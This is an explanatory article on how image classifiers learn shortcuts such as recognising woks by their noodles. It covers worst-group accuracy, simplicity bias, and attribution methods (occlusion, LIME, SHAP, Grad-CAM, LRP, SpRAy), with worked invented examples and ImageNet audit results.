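# Using explanation methods to find shortcuts and coverage gaps in image training data

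## How a classifier comes to recognise the surroundings instead of the object

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "wok" or "sailing boat". Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers collect thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody specifies what a wok looks like, so the network can base its answer on anything that regularly appears in photographs labelled "wok", including the curved wall of the pan or the noodles inside it.

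A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when the usual surroundings change. Many researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to involuntary movements of the person asking the question.

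Explanation methods show which parts of a picture a prediction depends on, so they can help catch shortcuts. They can also suggest what a dataset lacks. If a network needs noodles to recognise a wok, its training set probably held few empty woks.

### Average loss and the ordinary test set

For each training photograph the network outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function turns that output into a penalty. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Training then looks for the internal numbers that make the mean penalty over all n photographs as small as possible:

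average training loss = (1/n) × Σ −log p(correct label of photograph i)

This way of training is called empirical risk minimisation, and *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on correcting shortcuts, describes it as the standard approach. The formula doesn't include how the network arrives at a label, so a rule about noodles and a rule about the shape of the pan count as equally good if they produce the same probabilities.

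Before training, developers set aside a random part of the photographs, on which they later measure the network's accuracy. This test catches a network that has merely memorised its training pictures, but it misses shortcuts because a random split puts the same noodles in the same proportion of woks on both sides. The validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, has the same limitation. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model relying on a shortcut therefore keeps its high score through selection and evaluation.

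In a toy experiment for their survey *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had been classifying by location. At least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Finding out which rule the network uses requires a test set that differs from the training set in a known way, because all three rules work on images with the original layout.

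### An invented table of woks and frying pans

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as visual features that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. For a wok, the curved wall is a core feature and the food inside is a spurious one. Here, context means everything in the picture except the labelled object.

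The division between core and context depends on the task. If the label were "stir-fry", the noodles would be core and the pan would be context. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of water behind a bird, which is spurious when sorting birds by body shape but relevant when sorting them by habitat. No explanation method can determine which task the user intended.

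Now suppose a training set of 2,000 photographs, half of woks and half of frying pans. All the numbers are invented.

| | Noodles | No noodles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Frying pan | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The rule "noodles mean wok, no noodles mean frying pan" gets 800 woks and 950 frying pans right, which is 1,750 of 2,000, or 87.5%, without using shape. It scores about the same on a test set drawn the same way. A rule that used only shape might score 90%, and few people would suspect from the two scores that the rules relied on entirely different features. If noodles became equally common in both classes, the shape rule would still score 90%, but the noodle rule would drop to 50%, the same as chance, because for each wok it got right by finding noodles, it would get a frying pan with noodles wrong.

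Each of the four inner cells is a group, containing all images that share a class and the presence or absence of one contextual feature. Two of the groups are small, the 200 woks without noodles and especially the 50 frying pans with noodles. A dataset has a coverage gap when a group that occurs in the world is missing or very rare in the training set. Frying pans with noodles, at 2.5% of the photographs, would be such a gap.

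Average loss gives little weight to combinations of object and surroundings that have few images. A network that used only the noodles, and set its probabilities as well as that cue allows, would reduce the average loss from 0.69 (the loss from a coin toss, in natural logarithms) to 0.36. The 50 frying pans with noodles would each have a loss of about 2.8, but together they would add only 0.07 to the average. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. This network's worst-group accuracy would be zero, even on new images with the same mix of objects and surroundings as the training data.

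Real networks show the same gap in milder form. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water to make a dataset called Waterbirds. Most birds appeared on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst group, meaning its worst combination of bird type and background. The same network had labelled every group in the training set almost perfectly. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions one by one, so a perfect training score on a group with few images is no evidence that the network has learned a rule for it.

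Some combinations of object and surroundings have few training images because they are less common in the world, and others because of how the images were collected. Noodles go into woks more often than into frying pans, so even a perfectly representative collection would reproduce that imbalance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced. Others are sampling-induced, meaning that the collection process creates them. For example, one photographer might supply all the waterbird pictures and sign every one.

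Web searches exaggerate imbalances that already exist in the world, because a search for "ship" returns ships on water. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, tried to fill the gaps by searching for unusual combinations of object and setting by name. Their collection of about 21,000 images still has 1,606 ships on water but only 5 indoors, and only 7 frogs in snow. They also describe a gap caused by the choice of labels. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has classes for airliners and warplanes, which don't usually float, so it has almost no planes on water, even though seaplanes are not especially rare in the world.

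A spurious feature can also trigger the class label when the object is absent, which makes it a harmful spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that captioned a green, hilly landscape with no animals in it as a herd of grazing sheep.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias partly explains why a network would rely on noodles when it could also use the shape of the pan. This bias is the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple functions even when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well or better.

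Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with images made of two halves. One half held a handwritten zero or one, and the other held a small colour photograph of a car or a truck. Zero always appeared with a car and one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four common network designs learned only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, while swapping the digits scrambled them. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the car-or-truck task alone.

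In a further test on synthetic data, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue was always right. Small networks still used only the simple cue and got about 95%, so a network can rely on an easy cue even when it is less accurate. These are planted shortcuts, meaning spurious features that experimenters add to the data so that they know the right answer in advance. The easy and hard cues also differed far more in difficulty than noodles and the wall of a wok do, so the result shows how strong the bias can get but not how strong it is in ordinary photographs.

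A newer account says when the bias should give way. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe once, plus D bits for every training image because its predictions are imperfect. With N images the total is L + N × D. A shape rule has a high L and a low D, a noodle rule the reverse, so the shape rule becomes the cheaper one when

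N > (L of shape − L of noodles) / (D of noodles − D of shape)

If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe and saved 0.4 bits per photograph (invented figures again), the classifier would switch to it at 5,000 photographs, so the 2,000 photographs in the table would be too few. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured handwritten digits, where colour was the easy but unreliable cue. Across their set-ups, the predicted switching points and those observed in trained networks had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

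This seems to clash with Geirhos and colleagues, who warn that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset simply gets larger. The formula may reconcile the two. The noodle rule does worse per image than the shape rule only because 250 photographs break it. If every wok had noodles and no frying pan did, the two rules would do equally well per image, and the shape rule would never come out ahead, however many photographs of the same kind were added. Adding exceptions, which means adding photographs to the thin cells, does help.

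More data can even make a classifier rely on a shortcut. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to images of digits. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but took many examples to learn. Networks relied on shape, the simpler feature, at moderate dataset sizes and moved to the watermarks at large ones. Ease of learning is not the only factor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models also drift towards a spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier, and sometimes when the spurious feature is no easier to learn.

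### When context is legitimate

A classifier is sometimes right to use context. In the invented table, 94% of the pictures with noodles show woks, so "wok" is the sensible guess when steam obscures the pan.

People are also influenced by an object's surroundings. In *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, Lauer, Schmidt and Võ (2021) flashed objects on top of scenes and asked participants to name them. People named objects that belonged in the scene, such as perfume in a bathroom, more accurately than ones that did not, such as a pinecone. Compared with a meaningless scrambled background, a misleading scene reduced accuracy, but a fitting scene did not reliably improve it. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, found the same asymmetry when they asked people to reproduce an object's state, such as how far open a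 laptop had been. The effect was real but very small, as whether the scene fitted explained about 0.2% of the variation in errors. Context matters in many ways, and *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) varied ten of its properties in experiments on people, from the amount of surrounding scene to its timing.

Kattakinda and Feizi argue that people fall back on the surroundings when the object is hidden or unclear, whereas current networks use context indiscriminately. This distinction is a reasonable basis for judging a classifier. A wok classifier deserves criticism if it fails on an empty wok in plain view, but not for doing a little better when there is food in the pan.

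### Attribution maps and counterfactual images

An attribution map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap over the image, with the most influential regions in the strongest colour. If the high scores for "wok" fall on the noodles and the rim of the pan scores low, it is reasonable to suspect a shortcut. But the map shows only which regions mattered, not what about them mattered. High scores in the middle of a full wok could come from the noodles, their colour, or the curved metal showing between them.

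A counterfactual image is a version of a picture changed as little as possible so that the classifier gives it a different label. Comparing it with the original shows what the label depended on. If removing the noodles and leaving the pan alone changes the label from "wok" to "frying pan", this is stronger evidence of reliance on the noodles than a patch of colour on a heatmap would be. But the evidence covers only one photograph, and the edit may also have smudged the rim of the pan. Someone still has to count the empty woks in the training set before calling the failure a coverage gap.

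## How attribution maps are computed and compared

Attribution maps come from three main families of methods. The first hides parts of the image and records how the class score changes. The second combines the network's last internal feature maps, and the third passes the score backwards through the network to the pixels. The heatmaps look alike, but their values mean different things. Each map covers only one image, so finding a shortcut in a dataset requires a way to compare thousands of maps.

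### Hiding parts of the picture

The simplest method, occlusion, involves greying out a region of the image, running the classifier again, and recording how far the score falls. This works with any classifier because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. Greying out a single pixel rarely changes the score much, so the software usually divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.

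Suppose a photograph of a full wok has just two superpixels, the noodles and the pan, and a classifier gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Visible | Probability of "wok" |
|---|---|
| Noodles and pan | 0.80 |
| Noodles only | 0.70 |
| Pan only | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Hiding the noodles lowers the score by 0.50, and hiding the pan lowers it by 0.10. Hiding both lowers it by 0.70, more than the sum of the two separate drops, because each region partly compensates when the other is hidden. If either region alone were enough for a full score, hiding them one at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

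LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides many random combinations of superpixels instead. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if that superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the squared error, and versions close to the original picture count for more. The weights w are the attribution map. The fitted formula is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier behaves very non-linearly even near the original picture, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the software can measure how well the formula fits.

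In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of dividing an image into superpixels and found that the regions LIME highlighted varied strongly between them. The Quick-Shift algorithm, which LIME used, agreed least with the regions that people had marked as relevant. However, agreement with people is a doubtful standard for finding shortcuts, because an accurate map of a classifier that uses a shortcut should highlight regions that people consider irrelevant.

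SHAP divides the credit using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the regions one at a time to a blank picture. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) starts from this definition. In the table above, the noodles add 0.60 if they come first and 0.50 if they come second, so their value is 0.55. The pan's value is 0.15. The two values add up to 0.70, the difference in score between the full picture and the blank one.

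Computing exact Shapley values for just 20 regions requires scoring about a million combinations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that a LIME-style regression with a particular set of weights recovers these values, and can estimate them from a sample of the combinations. LIME's usual weights give different answers when regions interact.

All these methods give the classifier images with greyed-out regions, which may never have appeared in its training data. Part of any drop in score could therefore come from the grey region itself rather than the missing content. Tests with planted shortcuts can measure how far this and other problems make the maps unreliable.

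### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image classifiers, slides small pattern detectors across the picture. Its last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears at each position. ResNet-50, a widely used network of this kind, normally has 2,048 of them, each 7 cells by 7. (Singla and Feizi's audit of ImageNet used neural activation maps, which show one such feature at a time.)

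In many of these networks the class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' averages. Class activation mapping, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same weights before averaging, so that the positions survive:

map at position p = Σ (weight of feature k) × (value of feature k at p)

Suppose a network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The noodle-texture map has 4 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere, and the rim map has 2 in both left-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "wok" are 3 for the noodle-texture map and 1 for the rim map, the class activation map has 12 in each right-hand cell and 2 in each left-hand cell. Its average is 7, which is also the class score, leaving out any constant term.

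This works only if the network ends in an average followed by a single weighted sum. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, removes that requirement by taking its weights from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the class score changes as a value inside the network changes. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero.

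A coarse gradient-based attribution map takes only one forward pass and one partial backward pass to compute. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, attribute the popularity of gradient-based methods partly to how little computation they need. However, the map's low resolution can hide small details. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a small copyright tag ends up in the same cell as the grass around it.

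### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats the class score as an amount of "relevance" to share out. The output neuron divides it among the neurons that feed it, and those neurons divide their shares among the layer below, and so on down to the pixels, with the total staying the same at every layer.

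During classification, neuron i with output aᵢ contributes aᵢwᵢₖ to neuron k, where wᵢₖ is the weight of the connection. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends relevance back in proportion to those contributions:

relevance sent from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

A neuron's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives. To illustrate the rule, an invented network has three inputs, which measure noodles (2), rim (1) and kitchen background (1), and two hidden neurons, A and B, which feed one output.

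- A = 1 × noodles + 2 × rim = 2 + 2 = 4
- B = 2 × noodles − 1 × background = 4 − 1 = 3
- score for "wok" = 1 × A + 2 × B = 4 + 6 = 10

The backward pass splits the score of 10 into 4 for A and 6 for B. The noodles and rim contributed equally to A, so each gets 2. The noodles contributed 4 to B and the background contributed −1, a total of 3, so the noodles get 4/3 of B's relevance and the background gets −1/3.

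| | From A | From B | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Rim | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Background | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The negative figure means that the background counted against "wok". Occlusion would give the noodles a value of 8, compared with their LRP relevance of 10. Setting the noodles to zero leaves A at 2 and lowers B's sum to −1, which the usual kind of neuron outputs as 0, so the score falls from 10 to 2. Both figures are correct, because LRP divides up the score the network gave the original picture, while occlusion compares that score with the score for the altered picture.

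Conservation does not guarantee accuracy. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction. If B's relevance were split in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the noodles would get 4.8 from B and the background +1.2. The overall total would still be 10, but the background would now appear as evidence for a wok.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 4 and −3.9 would give shares of 40 and −39 times the neuron's relevance. One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a larger constant leaves relevance only on the stronger connections. Another variant gives extra weight to positive contributions. According to *Local Additive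 Feature Attribution* (2026), using different rules for different layers produces maps that match the model's behaviour better than any single rule does, although some rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that one of these rules conserves the total exactly only if the network has no bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their sums. Most real networks have bias terms. Newer designs also need additional rules. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) derives such rules for networks whose signals can skip layers.

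### From many heatmaps to a few clusters

An auditor can look through fifty heatmaps but probably not ten thousand. One way to summarize them is to calculate how much of the relevance lies outside the object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, with a box drawn around each object. In the longer preprint of the same title (2019), they divide the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it. A high ratio suggests that the classifier relies on context. But the ratio doesn't show whether the relevance outside the box falls on a tag or a hurdle, and an average over a class can hide a shortcut that affects only some of its pictures.

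Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same work, clusters the heatmaps instead. It first computes an LRP heatmap for every image in a class and shrinks each one, to a 20 by 20 grid in their experiments. It then builds a graph that links each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.

From the graph SpRAy computes a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 wherever two heatmaps share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and D lists each heatmap's number of links along its diagonal. The Laplacian is useful because of what happens when every heatmap i gets a number vᵢ:

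vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all links

The sum is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. Among sets of numbers with the same overall size, the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues make this sum lowest. Heatmaps in the same cluster therefore get nearly equal numbers, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use as coordinates.

The eigenvalues also indicate how many clusters there are. Four heatmaps that form two separate pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each cluster. Real clusters are usually connected to each other. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second one still indicates two clusters. SpRAy uses this jump, called the eigengap, to identify the number of clusters. A person then has to decide whether each cluster represents a sensible way of recognising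 the object.

### The horse with the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. The two ranked horse pictures above the rest almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

SpRAy separated the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures into four clusters. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two, it was on a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide photographs in the other. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which came from a single online collection, and apparently nobody had noticed it in years of using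 the dataset as a benchmark.

The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the label changed to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's answer. The case also points to a coverage gap, since the tags were distinctive of horse pictures and other combinations, such as cars with a copyright tag, must have been missing or very rare in the training data.

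The class "aeroplane" is better evidence for SpRAy than the famous horse example, because the same research group had already spotted the horse tag by looking at individual heatmaps. For aeroplanes, SpRAy isolated a cluster in which the neural network's relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the missing strips by copying the edge pixels, which for aeroplanes usually meant plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Filling the strips with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried, as one would expect if the network had learned to look for featureless borders.

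Heatmaps can also indicate that a classifier does not rely on a suspected shortcut. Both classifiers recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles. According to the preprint, the neural network's relevance was on the jumping horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdles, which accompanied a pose that the network recognised easily. A comparison of detection rates alone would suggest that both classifiers used the hurdles.

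### Where, but not what

A heatmap gives each location only one score, so it cannot separate the effects of colour, texture and shape in the same place. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so no choice of superpixels can explain the label. Hinns and Martens gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour. They note that a heatmap would probably show that the classifier relied on the background, but not that it relied on the background's colour.

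Clustering helps a little here. Delzer and Bender ran SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of which were red while all other digits were white, and found one cluster where the model recognised zeros by colour and another where it recognised them by shape. They also recommend clustering relevance from deeper layers, where features that overlap in the image tend to occupy separate channels. People can make little sense of relevance maps from those layers, so the auditor has to work out what a cluster means from the images in it.

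Position is a harder problem because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell. If two heatmaps each have all their relevance, a total of 1, in a single cell, the distance between them is 0 when they share that cell and √2 when they don't, whether the second cell holds the same tag in another corner or something else entirely. The split between upright and wide horse pictures was a harmless case of this. Hinns and Martens tested the effect by running SpRAy on handwritten digits placed in the four corners of the image, and the digits clustered by corner rather than by shape. Their evidence is a single scatter plot without error rates, but it fits the distance calculation. A tag that appears in different places could be spread over several clusters, each too small to attract attention, and two different cues in the same corner could be grouped into one cluster.

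If the objects have a standard layout, researchers can align the heatmaps first. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) does this with brain scans, warping each heatmap to a standard brain template before clustering. This doesn't work for photographs of objects such as woks, which have no standard template.

### Shortcut groups

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the position problem by comparing heatmaps from three models on every image. The first is the model under audit. The second learns to predict the suspected shortcut, such as the land or water background in Waterbirds. The third is a reference model that learns the real task from data in which the shortcut is roughly balanced across the classes.

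For each model, the method ranks the cells of a grid from least to most relevant. It then uses a linear fit to predict the audited model's ranks from the reference model's, and subtracts the prediction. It does the same for the shortcut model's ranks. If the two sets of residuals correlate, the audited model focuses on places that matter for the shortcut, beyond what the real task explains. The correlation is a sum over cells, so each cell's contribution can be plotted in a "shortcut map". Swapping the reference and shortcut models gives a "task map".

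In earlier work, some of the same researchers combined the rankings across the whole dataset before making these maps. This would have blurred a cue that sat in one corner in half the images and another corner in the rest. Achara and colleagues instead make a map for each image and then sort the maps into groups, usually eight. Their preferred sorting method, non-negative matrix factorisation, describes each map as a mixture of a few typical maps, so one image can belong to several groups. A cue that changes position between images can then show up as several distinct groups.

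The groups help find a model's mistakes. A model trained to tell blond hair from other hair in face photographs got nine of the ten most typical pictures in one group wrong. Most of the ten showed blond men, who were rare in its training data. The researchers also ranked unseen images by the error rates of their groups. Across all five datasets, the top fifth of the ranking contained well over a fifth of the errors.

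It is less clear that the maps locate the shortcut. On Waterbirds, hiding the eighth of the picture with the highest task values lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for hiding random regions. Hiding the eighth with the highest shortcut values raised accuracy by 1.3 points but slightly widened the gap between the best and worst groups. This may be an unfair test of a background shortcut, because hiding an eighth of a picture leaves most of a lake in view. The maps are also ambiguous, because a cell scores highly whether both models rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower.

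The method also uses a fixed grid, as SpRAy does, so it does not recognise a tag in the left corner and a tag in the right corner as the same thing. Achara and colleagues expect it to work better on faces and chest X-rays, which are roughly aligned, than on Waterbirds, but they leave the effect of alignment to future work. The method requires knowing in advance which shortcut to look for, with labels for it and enough images to build a balanced training set. SpRAy requires none of this, which is how it could find the aeroplane borders when nobody was looking for them.

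## Audits of ImageNet: woks, bowls and plates recognised by their food

SpRAy looks for patterns among heatmaps of single pictures. An auditor can instead start from the visual features that a network has learned to detect, and work out which of them each class depends on. Four research groups have done this for ImageNet, using classifiers designed between 2014 and 2023. Kitchen vessels are among the clearest cases they found, although the evidence is weaker than the headline numbers make it appear.

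### Noodles in the Activation Atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) examined InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded how strongly each neuron in a layer fired at one random position in each photograph. They then arranged these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the records and generated an artificial picture that would make the network respond in the same way. The atlas has regions for fur, water, fruit and many other things.

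The researchers roughly estimated how far each cell supported each class by multiplying the cell's activations by the gradient of the class score, much as Grad-CAM does. They could then compare two classes by plotting the cells that favoured one on the left and those that favoured the other on the right.

Food was the difference that stood out between "frying pan" and "wok". The wok side had a picture resembling noodles, which also strongly supported "carbonara", another ImageNet class. When the researchers pasted noodles into a photograph of a frying pan, the original label's score fell less than it had in their other examples. They attribute this to the noodle pictures being near the middle of the plot, where the two classes differ little. In one of the other examples, a small baseball changed the label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", apparently because one detector responds both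 to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

A larger test, which included these examples, used ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The label changed to the intended one in about two in five images, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each patch. These rates combine results from different patches, so they don't show how often noodles alone would change the label from frying pan to wok. The researchers also tried patches of random noise to check that the pictures weren't changing the label just by covering the original object.

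Carter and colleagues suspect that noodles appeared more often with woks than with frying pans in the training photographs. This inference from the model's behaviour to a coverage gap is plausible, but they did not count the photographs. Their patch also only added noodles to a frying pan, which doesn't show what the network would do with an empty wok.

### How Salient ImageNet selects features

Singla and Feizi replaced the hand-picked comparison with a procedure they could repeat for many classes. It begins with an adversarially robust model, a classifier trained to withstand small input changes designed to fool it. Such models are less accurate than standard ones, but their internal features are easier to visualise. They used a ResNet-50, in which each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 features plus a constant.

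For each class i, they first collected the training images that the robust model assigned to that class. They then calculated the importance of each feature j:

importance of j for class i = (mean value of feature j over those images) × (weight of feature j in the score for class i)

Suppose a food feature has a mean value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for "wok", while a rim feature has a mean of 1 and a weight of 2. Multiplying mean by weight gives the food feature an importance of 3 and the rim feature 2, so food ranks higher despite its smaller weight. The importances of all 2,048 features add up to the mean class score, apart from the constant.

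An earlier method looked for features associated with the model's mistakes. Singla and Feizi avoided this approach because a shortcut may give the right answer on every available picture, leaving no mistakes to find. But their own formula averages only over pictures that the model labels "wok", so it misses an empty wok that the model labels "frying pan".

They kept the five most important features per class and showed each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the five images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps of where it was active. They also saw copies of those images altered by software to exaggerate whatever the feature responded to. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the exaggerated copy showed that the feature responded to the wires.

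The workers had to decide whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, Singla and Feizi recorded the feature as spurious for that class. In a first trial, they had defined a spurious feature as something one could remove without changing the label. Workers put a dog's limbs in that category, because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. The final version therefore asked whether the feature was part of the object.

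The study covered 232 classes with five features each, or 1,160 features. Workers judged 160 of them to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. The researchers chose classes on which a standard or a robust model did especially well or especially badly, so these totals are not estimates for ImageNet as a whole. Spurious features were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked features than among the top three, so examining more features per class would probably have found more spurious ones.

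### Adding noise to the food

Judging a feature spurious only establishes that it is not part of the object. To find out whether ordinary classifiers depend on it, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class in which the feature was most active, about 5% of the roughly 1,300 available. They turned the feature's heatmap into a soft mask, with values from 0 (leave this pixel alone) to 1 (full effect), and used it to add random noise:

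noisy image = original image + σ × (random noise × mask)

σ sets the strength of the noise. At σ = 0.25, the level they used for most tests, a person can still see what is in the picture. They preferred noise to blacking out the region because a black patch, like the grey patches used in occlusion, could lower accuracy by itself.

The workers had seen only five of the 65 images for each feature, so the method assumes that the other 60 show the same thing. A second group of workers compared the five most activating images with the five least activating ones. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority of these workers said that the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets.

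The table gives the results for three vessels on a standard ResNet-50. The last column converts each drop into a number of pictures.

| Class | Feature | Workers' verdict | Drop in accuracy (points) | Net loss, out of 65 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 895 | spurious | 46.2 | 30 |
| Wok | 2000 | spurious | 38.5 | 25 |
| Wok | 628 | core | 1.5 | 1 |
| Soup bowl | 1296 | spurious | 49.2 | 32 |
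| Soup bowl | 895 | spurious | 46.2 | 30 |
| Soup bowl | 840 | spurious | 33.8 | 22 |
| Plate | 2025 | spurious | 36.9 | 24 |
| Plate | 43 | spurious | 32.3 | 21 |

Most of the workers who saw the two spurious wok features judged that both respond mainly to food. Adding noise to the food made the network stop recognising 25 or 30 woks, compared with one when the noise was on a part of the pan itself.

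Feature 895 appears under both "wok" and "soup bowl". A food detector that supports both classes does little to distinguish them, which may be one reason the standard network often mislabelled these vessels, even in its own training images. It correctly labelled 71% of the woks, 79% of the soup bowls and 65% of the plates, compared with over 95% for many of the animals in the study. Similarly, Singla and Feizi identify feature 2025 as food that "plate" shares with "ice cream".

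### How far to trust the wok figures

Each feature was tested on 65 pictures, so one picture equals about 1.5 percentage points. The core result for "wok" therefore comes from a single picture, and the two food results differ by only five pictures. The order of the spurious features in the table means little, but the difference between 1 picture and 25 is too large to explain by chance.

Each feature was also tested on its own 65 pictures. The food results come from the woks in which the food feature was most active, presumably very full ones, and the core result comes from a different selection. The food results therefore don't mean that 46% of all woks depend on their food to be recognised, because a wok with a few vegetables at the bottom might not have been in the test.

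The masks also differ in size and strength, so the same σ can add more total noise to one feature than to another. At σ = 0.25, the average change to a picture, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes, was 49.0 for wok feature 895 but only 34.2 for the core feature. Singla and Feizi therefore raised σ to 0.4 for the core feature, which brought its average change to 51.4. Its accuracy drop rose from one picture to two, so the wok result still holds when the amounts of noise are similar.

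Singla and Feizi report such matched comparisons for 15 classes and describe the trends as similar, but in four of the 15 the core feature mattered at least as much as the spurious one. For "house finch", noise of the same size caused a 60.0-point drop when applied to the core feature and a 24.6-point drop when applied to the spurious one, the reverse of the original finding. Wok is the only vessel among the 15, so these figures don't show whether "soup bowl" and "plate" would pass the same check.

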